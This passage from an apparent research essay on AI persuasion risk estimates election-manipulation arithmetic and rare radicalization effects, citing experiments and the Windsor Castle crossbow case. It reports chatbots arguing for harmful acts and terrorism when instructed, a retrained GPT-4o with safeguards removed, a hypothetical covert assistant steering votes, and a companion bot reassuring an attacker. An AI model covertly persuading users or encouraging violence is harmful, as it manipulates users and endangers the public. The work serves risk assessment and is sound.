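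*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) shows how to directly test claims about the largest individual effects in a trial, such as the claim that the tenth-largest effect was at most 20 points. Rejecting that claim would establish that at least ten people moved by more than 20 points, but failing to reject it would not establish that fewer than ten did. The test is therefore better for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe.

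### How much persuasion varies between people

All these limits allow for behaviour that may be very unusual in practice. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues from a large set of experiments that political information moves different groups in the same direction and by about the same amount, however far apart their views start. The usual effect is about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

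In one of these experiments, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax and then rated the idea on a seven-point scale. Among people recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among policy professionals, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock calls these effects qualitatively similar, although Republicans moved about twice as far in each sample. He rejects the idea that information affects everybody identically, and argues mainly that it rarely pushes a group away from the position it supports. Coppock (2016) earlier found no such backlash in 20 experiments, in any subgroup defined by demographics or prior attitudes. This partly supports the assumption that no individual reacts that way, but a group's average support can rise even if some members' support falls.

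Political advertisements show a similar pattern. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across experiments. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally. Applying Cantelli's inequality requires the standard deviation across individuals, but the 0.07 measures variation between experiments, each of which averaged the responses of hundreds of people.

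Other political scientists doubt that the similarity extends beyond these experiments. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), Jamie Druckman objects that Coppock did not explore differences in people's ability and motivation to think about a message, or the effects of targeted messages. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected specific subgroups differently. The evidence on targeting is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but also large studies in which targeting added little to a good general message.

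Experiments with AI give more direct signs that people differ. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot. When nobody told them the right answers, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying difficult thinking were the most resistant. Changing a quiz answer has no real consequences, so the 48% figure is weak evidence about p for a serious threat. But the questionnaire result shows that susceptibility is partly predictable, and a persuader who could predict it would do better than the average.

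Strong convictions do not always protect people from persuasion either. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had an AI dispute claims of election fraud with 1,802 Republicans who believed them. The firmest believers changed their minds the most, though they also had the most room to change.

The persuasive effort with the larger average effect can be the less effective one for someone who needs large shifts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which arguing for a conspiracy theory moved people 13.6 points on average and arguing against it moved them 12.1. But 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the argument was against the theory, compared with 7% when it was for the theory.

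Those shares count changes from before to after, which are not quite individual effects, partly because people selected for an extreme first answer are likely to give a milder one the second time (regression to the mean). To check for this, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) included a control group of 203 conspiracy believers who talked to an AI about unrelated subjects, such as cats and dogs. The number of large changes in such a group indicates how many to expect without persuasion.

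### Whether similar groups make the average sufficient

Similar average effects across groups don't show that individuals respond similarly, because individual effects also vary within each group. A developer therefore can't use comparisons between groups to establish that the average is a fair guide to everyone. By Cantelli's inequality, if the average effect is one point, guaranteeing that no more than 0.1% of people move 50 points requires a standard deviation of individual effects of about 1.5 points or less, which group comparisons can't establish.

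Narrow is a counterexample. Suppose the 2% of people it moves are spread evenly among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, young and old. Its average effect is one point in every group, so a researcher would find parallel persuasion and no backlash, even though one person in fifty had moved by 50 points. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) distinguishes systematic variation, which researchers can explain with characteristics they have recorded, from idiosyncratic variation, which they cannot. Group averages capture only the systematic part. Recording more characteristics helps if one of them identifies the susceptible people, but the relevant one may be a recent divorce or a grudge against a manager, which surveys rarely cover.

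Smaller numbers of susceptible people are harder still to notice. If one person in 1,000 moves by 50 points and nobody else moves, the average rises by 0.05 points. In a subgroup of 1,000 volunteers, split evenly between two arms and with a standard deviation of 20 points in their opinions, the estimated average effect is typically off by about 1.3 points by chance. With 34,000 volunteers, as many as in the advertising experiments, the typical error would still be about 0.2 points. Even a trial large enough to detect a rise of 0.05 points could not show whether one person moved by 50 points or 1,000 people each moved by 0.05.

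The evidence that different groups respond similarly makes it unlikely that a small average effect hides large opposite shifts by whole parties or age groups. It also suggests that a campaign would gain little by targeting people by party or age. Both points make threats that need a mass opinion shift less worrying.

One can also fairly object that worst-case limits are too pessimistic. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* makes this point about the limits for yes-or-no outcomes, which populations reach only under extreme conditions. A developer can reasonably ignore the possibility that half of the population swaps places with the other half. But an any-few threat requires only one employee among 1,000 to respond very differently from the rest.

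## Election manipulation: many voters, small shifts

One employee in 1,000 who responds very differently from the rest could ruin a company, but in an election that person has only one vote. A candidate's gain is the sum of the effects on everyone the campaign talks to, which equals the number of people multiplied by the average effect. If 100,000 voters each become one percentage point more likely to choose the candidate, the candidate can expect 1,000 more votes. The gain is the same if the campaign wins over 1,000 of them and has no effect on the other 99,000. The average already accounts for people who become less likely to choose the candidate.

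An average effect is therefore close to the right evidence for a mass-shift threat, but most experiments measure opinions rather than votes, and only among people who agreed to have the conversation.

### The vote arithmetic

A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

net switches = V × e × d × r

V is the number of voters the persuader can contact, and e is the share of them who engage. The net shift, d, is the share of engaged voters who switch to the persuader's candidate minus the share who switch away, and r is the fraction of that shift that lasts until polling day. The persuader changes the result if V × e × d × r exceeds half the margin, since each switch closes the gap by two votes. Bringing out a supporter who would have stayed at home counts as half a switch.

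Suppose five million people vote and the margin is 0.5 points, or 25,000 votes. To change the result, a persuader needs about 12,500 voters to switch sides. Someone who controls a chatbot that 30% of voters use can reach 1.5 million of them. A net shift of one point among those voters, if it lasts until polling day, produces 15,000 switches, which is enough. A campaign that texts all five million voters and gets answers from 1.7% has 85,000 conversations, so the same one-point shift produces 850 switches. To win, the texting campaign would have to convert 14.7% of the people who answer.

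The size of the electorate cancels out, so the same estimate can be written as a margin:

largest margin the persuader can overturn = 2 × (share of all voters who engage) × d × r

This comes to 0.6 points for the chatbot and 0.034 points for the texting campaign. The difference comes entirely from how many people engage.

### How far one conversation moves a vote

The closest measurements of d come from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they had people exchange three to five rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants said how they would vote if the election were held that day, both before and after the conversation.

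The main comparison is between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the rival's, so it combines the effects of two persuaders. In the United States, people who talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 points more likely to choose Kamala Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump AI, and 2.2 points less likely to choose Donald Trump, so the gap between the candidates differed by 5.3 points. If each AI accounted for half of that difference, one AI changed the gap by about 2.6 points, or 1.3 net switches per 100 people. People's answers before and after the conversations suggest that the split was fairly even. The same calculation gives larger figures for the other two countries.

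| Election | Extra support for a candidate among people who talked to that candidate's AI, not the rival's | Net switches per 100 people from one AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 points | 1.3 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney 8.4 points, Poilievre 9.8 points | 4.6 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Nawrocki 6.3 points | 3.9 |

People stated these intentions right after the conversation, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the American conversations, supporters who talked to an AI arguing for their own candidate also rated themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote, while the AI did not detectably discourage the other side's supporters from voting.

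Shifts are larger in studies of policy opinions. In a 2025 study with 76,977 responses from about 42,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most advanced models they tested moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, one openly persuasive conversation moved answers to a yes-or-no question about an economic policy by 21 points. That is more than the 14.7% conversion rate the texting campaign needs.

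But a voter whom a chatbot persuades about a tax may still vote for the same party as before. If one in ten people persuaded on a policy also switched their vote, a made-up rate for illustration, a 21-point shift on the policy would produce about two switches per 100 people. Putting the policy figure straight into the formula assumes that all of them switch, which is hard to believe because voters have many other reasons for choosing a party. There is also no reason to expect a fixed rate, since Hackenburg and colleagues detected no correlation between a chatbot's effects on attitudes and its effects on petition signing.

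Referendums are an exception because a voter's opinion of the policy largely determines their vote. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic substances, and an AI arguing for it moved strong opponents by about 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect may have been so much larger than in the presidential race because most voters had probably heard far less about psychedelics than about Trump.

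### How many voters will talk

People in these experiments were paid to have the conversation, but voters can ignore it. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting voters' attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text voters it had identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 answered, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in that November's midterms that got answers from 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

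Vector Political, which sells the service, gives a higher figure. One of its partners put the response rate at 5–10% and said that 10–20% of those who respond go on to exchange ten or more texts (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. The two statements agree if he counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. Either way, few voters have anything like the nine-minute chats in the 2025 experiments, and some replies are presumably requests to stop.

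Short exchanges probably persuade less, too, because they leave little room for evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with facts. In Canada, the gain for Pierre Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5 when Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence. The head of Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, told Javaid that its bots introduce themselves, say a sentence and ask a question.

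More computing power would not solve this problem, because the limit is the number of people who want to talk to a campaign chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations in a day. At one net switch per 100 conversations, a campaign that needs 12,500 switches needs 1.25 million conversations. At a response rate of 1.7%, it would have to text about 74 million people to get them, but the example has only five million voters.

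An ordinary text reminder, which needs no answer, could gain more votes than the AI. Text reminders raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern University's *political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. At that rate, reminding 2.5 million supporters would bring out about 6,250 extra votes, whereas the AI's 850 switches narrow the gap by 1,700. Advertisements also reach people who never agreed to watch them, although *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found seven models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in tests on 19,145 people.

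Cost estimates that allow for this difficulty still favour AI, though not by much. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, counted both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon reports their result as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. If a persuaded voter means a net switch, 12,500 of them would cost between $600,000 and $940,000 with AI and $1.25 million without it. A campaign that can afford the AI method can often afford the traditional one too. The calculation also assumes that the cost per voter doesn't rise, but it does once a campaign has talked to everyone who is willing to talk.

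The midterm results are weaker evidence against effective AI persuasion than they appear. Tadepalli points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He argues that effective AI persuasion would have produced a late swing to the Republicans. But these were still advertisements, so the results may not apply to other forms of AI persuasion, and polls can miss by several points for reasons unrelated to persuasion. A four-point polling error would also hide a half-point swing, which is enough to decide the election in the example.

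Reports by AI developers on foreign influence operations also suggest that reach is the main obstacle. OpenAI's first such report, published in 2024, covered five operations. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how much traction an operation gains with real audiences. Many of the operators had OpenAI's ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The models were weaker then, but even a better-written post has to reach people to persuade them. A more serious limitation is that developers can report only the operations they catch, which may be the less skilled ones.

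### What survives until polling day

Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the American presidential experiment, Lin and colleagues found that about 34% remained after 41 days. If one third of the effect persisted, the chatbot in the example would keep only 5,000 of its 15,000 switches, well short of the 12,500 needed. To reach 12,500, it could lose no more than about a sixth of its effect.

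The effects of persuasion fade, which is a good reason to doubt that a campaign that has one conversation with each voter in September would work. Fading matters less if the campaign waits until the last few days, although early voters will already have voted and rivals will be competing for the same attention. It hardly matters with an assistant that people use every week, because whoever controls the assistant can renew the effect until the polls close. The covert campaign in the eight-week experiment worked this way, so its one-point result already reflects some forgetting.

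Opponents can also counter AI persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the AI's effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief intervention beforehand gives some protection. A rival campaign can run its own chatbot. If the two chatbots are equally persuasive and reach similar voters, their effects roughly cancel.

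All of these defences depend on somebody knowing that the persuasion is happening. A rival can answer a text that a million people received, but would struggle to answer remarks that an assistant worded differently in each private conversation, to people who didn't realize anyone was trying to persuade them. Voters' limited attention, which protects them from campaigns, also makes it harder for corrections to reach them once they have been manipulated.

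### When the persuader controls the assistant

An assistant that people already use doesn't have to compete for their attention. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the wording of the question. The 30% in the example is within that range, but the surveys cover all chatbots combined. To reach as many people, a single developer would need a dominant share of the market or would have to bring politics into conversations about other things.

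The one-point shift comes from the covert campaign in the eight-week experiment. The campaign's effect of 0.034 standard deviations is equivalent to one percentage point on the yes-or-no policy question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their argument is strong for threats that depend on open persuasion.

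One point probably overestimates how far a hostile assistant could shift a vote. The chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, whereas an assistant working for one candidate can convert only people who don't already support that candidate. If half of its users already support the candidate, the net shift is half a point and the number of switches falls to 7,500. The outcome measured was also opinion about a policy, so the number falls further if only some of the people who change their minds change their vote.

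The estimate could be too low in other respects, because a hostile assistant could argue about dozens of policies instead of one, and about the candidates themselves. It is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, chance would typically move it by about 0.04 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's starting views, which is more than the estimated effect. Adjustment would reduce the error, but an inability argument should still use the largest effect consistent with the data rather than the best guess.

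Ordinary assistants seem to do little of this unless someone tells them to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clear persuasive effect when models were instructed to argue for a side. When models answered in their usual way, the effect was too small to matter by a standard fixed in advance.

CITP researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races ask their own accounts the same questions in the last days before the midterms, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, two recommended a candidate outright. With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This slant pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so it would tend to harden opinions rather than change the election result.

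The audit also shows that outsiders can detect a small slant, so anyone planning a covert campaign risks exposure. But comparing memory settings would miss a bias present in both. Only the ratings of the answers could reveal such a bias, and CITP used AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to rate them. Those models might share the bias.

Parties may be able to influence assistants without controlling them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republican economic message than of the Democratic one. The study suggests that models reproduce a message more coherently when a party repeats it consistently across its campaign material, official records and the press. Such repetition could help a campaign reach voters through assistants it doesn't control, but its rivals can do the same, and a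 coherent summary won't necessarily change how someone votes.

### Which elections are at risk

The table applies the formula for the largest margin to several cases. The shifts for the texting campaigns come from the American and Canadian experiments and probably overstate the effect of texting, since those conversations were longer than most text exchanges.

| Persuader | Voters who engage | Net shift (points) | Left on polling day | Largest margin it could overturn (points) |
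|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting campaign, American shift | 1.7% | 1.3 | All | 0.04 |
| Texting campaign, Canadian shift | 1.7% | 4.6 | All | 0.16 |
| The same, six weeks early | 1.7% | 4.6 | One third | 0.05 |
| Covert assistant | 30% | 1 | All | 0.6 |
| Covert assistant, half its users already on side | 30% | 0.5 | All | 0.3 |
| The same, one conversion in ten changes a vote | 30% | 0.05 | All | 0.03 |
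| Assistant that argues openly, Canadian shift | 30% | 4.6 | All | 2.8 |

A developer can use this evidence to argue that its model would not let an outside campaign with little reach overturn a half-point margin in a contest between well-known candidates. The argument should also hold for better models, because even a model that out-persuades champion debaters can only persuade voters who reply. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for training would add about 3.2 points to a model's effect on opinion. Even if that entire increase turned into votes, the texting campaign would gain only about 2,700 switched votes.

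The argument does not cover very close races. If the margin among five million voters is 1,000 votes, the texting campaign's 850 switches would decide the result. Campaigns have always had many ordinary ways to win races that close, so the developer can more realistically claim that its model adds little to those methods. Referendums on unfamiliar subjects also need separate evidence, because opinions about them shift more and affect votes more directly.

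It is also unclear whether someone who controlled a widely used assistant could change election results. Under the less favourable assumptions in the table, they could overturn almost none, and under the more favourable ones they could decide many close elections. The last row is probably out of reach, because users would notice an assistant that kept campaigning, and many would leave. But a covert assistant operates in every constituency at once, so its controller doesn't have to guess which race will be close. If control of a legislature depends on a handful of seats, small shifts everywhere could matter more than a large shift in one place.

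A safety case should therefore treat a campaign that rents the model and a person or system that controls the assistant as separate threats. The campaign is limited by its reach, which the developer can estimate from response rates. To assess the threat from whoever controls the assistant, the developer needs a tight upper limit on how far it could covertly shift votes. In the example, that limit is 0.83 percentage points, the shift at which 1.5 million users produce 12,500 switches. If the true effect were zero and voters were evenly divided, an experiment would need roughly 28,000 people in each group for its 95% confidence interval to exclude a shift of that size. Asking people beforehand how they planned to vote would reduce that number considerably, but probably not to the size of the eight-week experiment, which had 3,160 people across three groups.

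## Radicalization: a few people out of very many, each moved a long way

An experiment with 28,000 people in each group could show that a covert assistant is too weak to swing an election decided by half a percentage point, but it would be far too small to show that a chatbot will not turn any of its users into a killer. Lone-actor violence is an any-few threat, since one attacker is enough, and the pool of possible attackers is everyone who uses the chatbot.

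The difficulty of getting strangers to pay attention and reply limits campaign chatbots, but it gives little protection against radicalization. Lonely or angry users start the conversation themselves and may come back to it every night.

### Radical opinions and radical acts

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) gives reasons to doubt that a developer can measure this threat with an opinion scale. A model that cannot make people approve of violence might still make them commit it. The paper separates opinion from action and pictures each as a pyramid.

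The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at its base, then people who sympathize with it, then people who think it justifies violence, and at the top the few who feel a personal duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and someone near the top of one pyramid may be at the bottom of the other.

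McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. They focus on jihadist violence, where polls implied that about 50,000 adults in Britain, and as many in the United States, thought suicide bombing of civilians was at least sometimes justified, while perhaps hundreds had acted. In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) describe a similar gap for that American conspiracy theory, which they consider a relatively small threat of violence even though millions share its beliefs.

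Some people without radical opinions also take part in violence, for revenge, status, escape or love. This makes attitude tests a less reliable proxy for the risk of violence, because even without changing someone's opinions, a model might still give them the sense of purpose that gets them to act.

Average effects are more informative about violent movements, because these need thousands of recruits. The recruits also have to find one another. McCauley and Moskalenko cite Marc Sageman's research on 172 jihadists, which found that family and friendship ties were the key to how people joined. A private chat with a machine doesn't provide those ties.

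Lone attackers can act without such ties. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest two types. Like school shooters, "disconnected-disordered" attackers have a grievance, few friends and often depression. "Caring-compelled" attackers are socially normal people whose unusual sympathy for victims drives them to punish whoever is responsible. A chatbot that offers company and agreement is probably more dangerous for the first type, but no ethical experiment could test that directly.

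### One case in ten million

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and moves one in ten million of them to an attack they would not otherwise have carried out. That makes 100 attackers. Now suppose 3,000 people talk to the same chatbot in a trial, and the researchers follow them for long enough to record any attack. The expected number of cases is 0.0003, and the chance of seeing none is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^3,000 ≈ 99.97%

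The average would not reveal the problem either. If one user in ten million moved by the full 100 points on a scale of willingness to use violence, and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.00001 points. With 3,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would typically shift the estimate by about half a point, 50,000 times as much. A trial that finds no average effect is therefore compatible with 100 attacks.

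Finding no cases in a trial puts some limit on how common they are. If each person has a probability p of becoming a case, the chance of no cases among n people is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, a limit statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, the trial would have had a more than 95% chance of including at least one case.

| People who talk to the model | Chance of seeing a case if the rate is 1 in 10 million | Upper limit on the rate if there are no cases | Cases among a billion users at that limit |
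|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 42,000 (as in the large 2025 study of policy opinions) | 0.4% | 1 in 14,000 | 71,000 |
| 30 million | 95% | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The limit in the first row is 0.1%, the success rate that Dassanayake and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable threshold. In a pool of a billion people, that rate would allow a million attackers. Keeping the chance of even one attacker below 1% would require p to be below about one in 100 billion, and there are not enough people alive to test that. A developer can therefore state a rate it will tolerate without being able to show by experiment that its model will never radicalize anyone.

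### What the conspiracy experiments found

The experiments closest to radicalization concern conspiracy theories. In the best-known early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

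In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find what caused the effect. The effect persisted when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, and when they replaced it with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

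AI can also strengthen conspiracy beliefs. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for it or against it. In the first experiment, shifts of at least 40 points were more than twice as common when the AI argued against the theory. Radicalization depends on moving a few people a long way, so this result is mildly reassuring. But the 100-point scale may explain part of the difference. People started at 55 on average, which left less room to rise than to fall, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40.

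One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After a conversation with GPT-4o, the participant was 99% confident and wrote about the need to stand up to people in power. A second conversation, which rebutted the false claims in the first, lowered the participant's confidence to 10%. A single chat can evidently change a stated belief a great deal, but a belief that is reversed within the same session is much weaker than one that would lead someone to kill.

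The last of the four experiments came closer to measuring action. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, three of the four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, yet none produced a statistically significant rise in that share. This fits the view that people's opinions can change without their actions changing. But people may avoid posting in favour of a conspiracy theory because it would embarrass them, and embarrassment restrains someone less when they act in secret.

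Some participants were much easier to move than others. Pooling all four experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated the gap in belief between people the AI argued into a theory and people it argued out of one. The gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI moved further and frequent AI users moved less, while age and politics made no reliable difference.

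Experiments like these could easily miss the most vulnerable people. *Just the Facts* excluded participants who failed attention checks or wrote incoherently. This protects data quality, but it could also remove someone in the middle of a psychotic episode.

### Whether models will argue for violence

A model that refuses to argue for violence will not talk anyone into it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a simulated user in which Gemini 2.5 Pro followed an instruction to argue for joining the terrorist group ISIS. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user to commit 59 of 100 clearly harmful acts, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Other models, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, almost always refused to argue for these acts.

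Refusals also vary between versions of a model. According to Kowal and colleagues, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme acts when asked was more than 50 percentage points lower in a later version. In the newest conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 complied with only 21% of instructions to promote a theory and usually argued against it instead, while Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 97%.

A model's refusals cannot support an inability argument, which has to hold with every safeguard off. When Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, the share of mass-murder topics on which it tried to persuade rose from 48% to 93%. A developer that relies on refusals is arguing that its safeguards work, so it needs evidence that determined users cannot get around them.

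### A companion chatbot and a plot to kill the Queen

The best-documented case of a chatbot encouraging an attacker predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, who was carrying a loaded crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He said he had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A court later sentenced him to nine years in prison (Melley, 2023, *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*).

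According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), Chail conceived the plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, until 2 December. Over the next three weeks he told his companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin and that his purpose was to kill the Queen. When he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, the chatbot's reply reassured him.

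The chatbot may have strengthened Chail's resolve, but it did not give him the idea. One psychiatrist thought his lonely, depressed and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Another, who disagreed about much of the diagnosis, thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Chail himself said that being united with Sarai, the chatbot, after death was quite a big motive.

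But the chatbot had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he gave himself up because he remembered this, and the judge accepted that explanation. The chatbot may have contributed both to his going to the castle and to his surrender.

A standard persuasion experiment would probably have missed this danger, because the researchers choose the position the model argues for. Chail's companion agreed with what he already wanted, and nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone instructed it to radicalize him.

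### Plots and lawsuits since 2025

Since the start of 2025, plotters have used generative AI in at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America. The count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which concentrates on how plotters prepared their attacks. The German broadcaster DW also reports a rise in the use of AI for planning during 2025. These cases are weak evidence about persuasion, because someone who asks for help with an attack has usually already decided to carry it out.

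The count also has to be compared with how common chatbot use is among similar people. If half the young men in a country use chatbots and chatbots have no effect on violence, about half of its young male attackers will still have used one.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 in a complaint that cites a mass shooting at Florida State University (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). British Columbia sued in September over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, claiming that a single call to the police could have prevented it (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That claim concerns a failure to warn rather than persuasion.

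Eight more American states sued OpenAI in October (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

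The company also says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. A few of them could still be very heavy users. If 99 teenagers in 100 spent ten minutes each and the last one spent eight and a half hours, the average would be 15 minutes.

Individuals have also sued. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* describes suits alleging that long use fed delusions or led to suicide and murder-suicide, and notes that OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the past. In another suit, a woman says ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of an ex-boyfriend who was stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Plaintiffs sue over the worst outcomes, so even if every allegation is true, the suits provide little evidence of how often such things happen.

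### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI has published figures that come closer to a rate. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares are roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement could change the numbers considerably.

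The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic, regardless of what its model writes. Most of them are no danger to others. But the figures show that an any-few threat can have a large pool of vulnerable people. If only one in 10,000 of those 560,000 people acted on a chatbot's encouragement, there would be 56 cases.

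### Whether the attackers were already on the path

Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, has warned that extremists could build a "terrorist chatbot" to draw users into extreme beliefs. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, discusses the warning and the strength of the evidence for it. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning rather than transform terrorism overnight.

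To argue that the attackers in the documented cases were heading for violence anyway, a developer would have to show that they would have acted without the chatbot. Their earlier interest in violence does not establish that. Chail's case partly supports the argument, since both the plan and the weapon came before the chatbot. But if 99% of people with radical ideas never act, then many people are already partway to violence, and each of them needs a smaller push than somebody with no interest in it. In the earlier example with a normal curve, a tiny shift in everyone's willingness increased the number of people beyond the threshold by about a sixth.

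Sceptics can also point out that chatbots dissuade people, which the conspiracy experiments and Chail's surrender both support. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), from the extremism research group ISD, treats chatbots as both a risk and an opportunity to intervene, and recommends designing them for prevention as well as for limiting harm.

A chatbot that talked 200 people out of violence and 100 into it would make the world safer. That would be a good reason to release it, but it would not support an inability argument, because the model could clearly cause the harm. The benefit would also depend on the model's normal behaviour, which a recruiter could try to override with instructions.

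### Data that could settle the question

The most direct evidence would be the incidence of violence (the number of new cases per person per year) among people who use chatbots and people who don't. Call the two yearly rates r₁ and r₀. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about this many people in each group for a year:

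n ≈ 7.84 × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₁ − r₀)²

Suppose one non-user in a million carries out a serious attack each year. If chatbots doubled that rate, the study would need about 24 million people in each group to detect the increase. If they added one attack per ten million users, as in the earlier example, the study would need about 1.6 billion in each group. The 100 extra attacks could go undetected even if researchers had records on every user.

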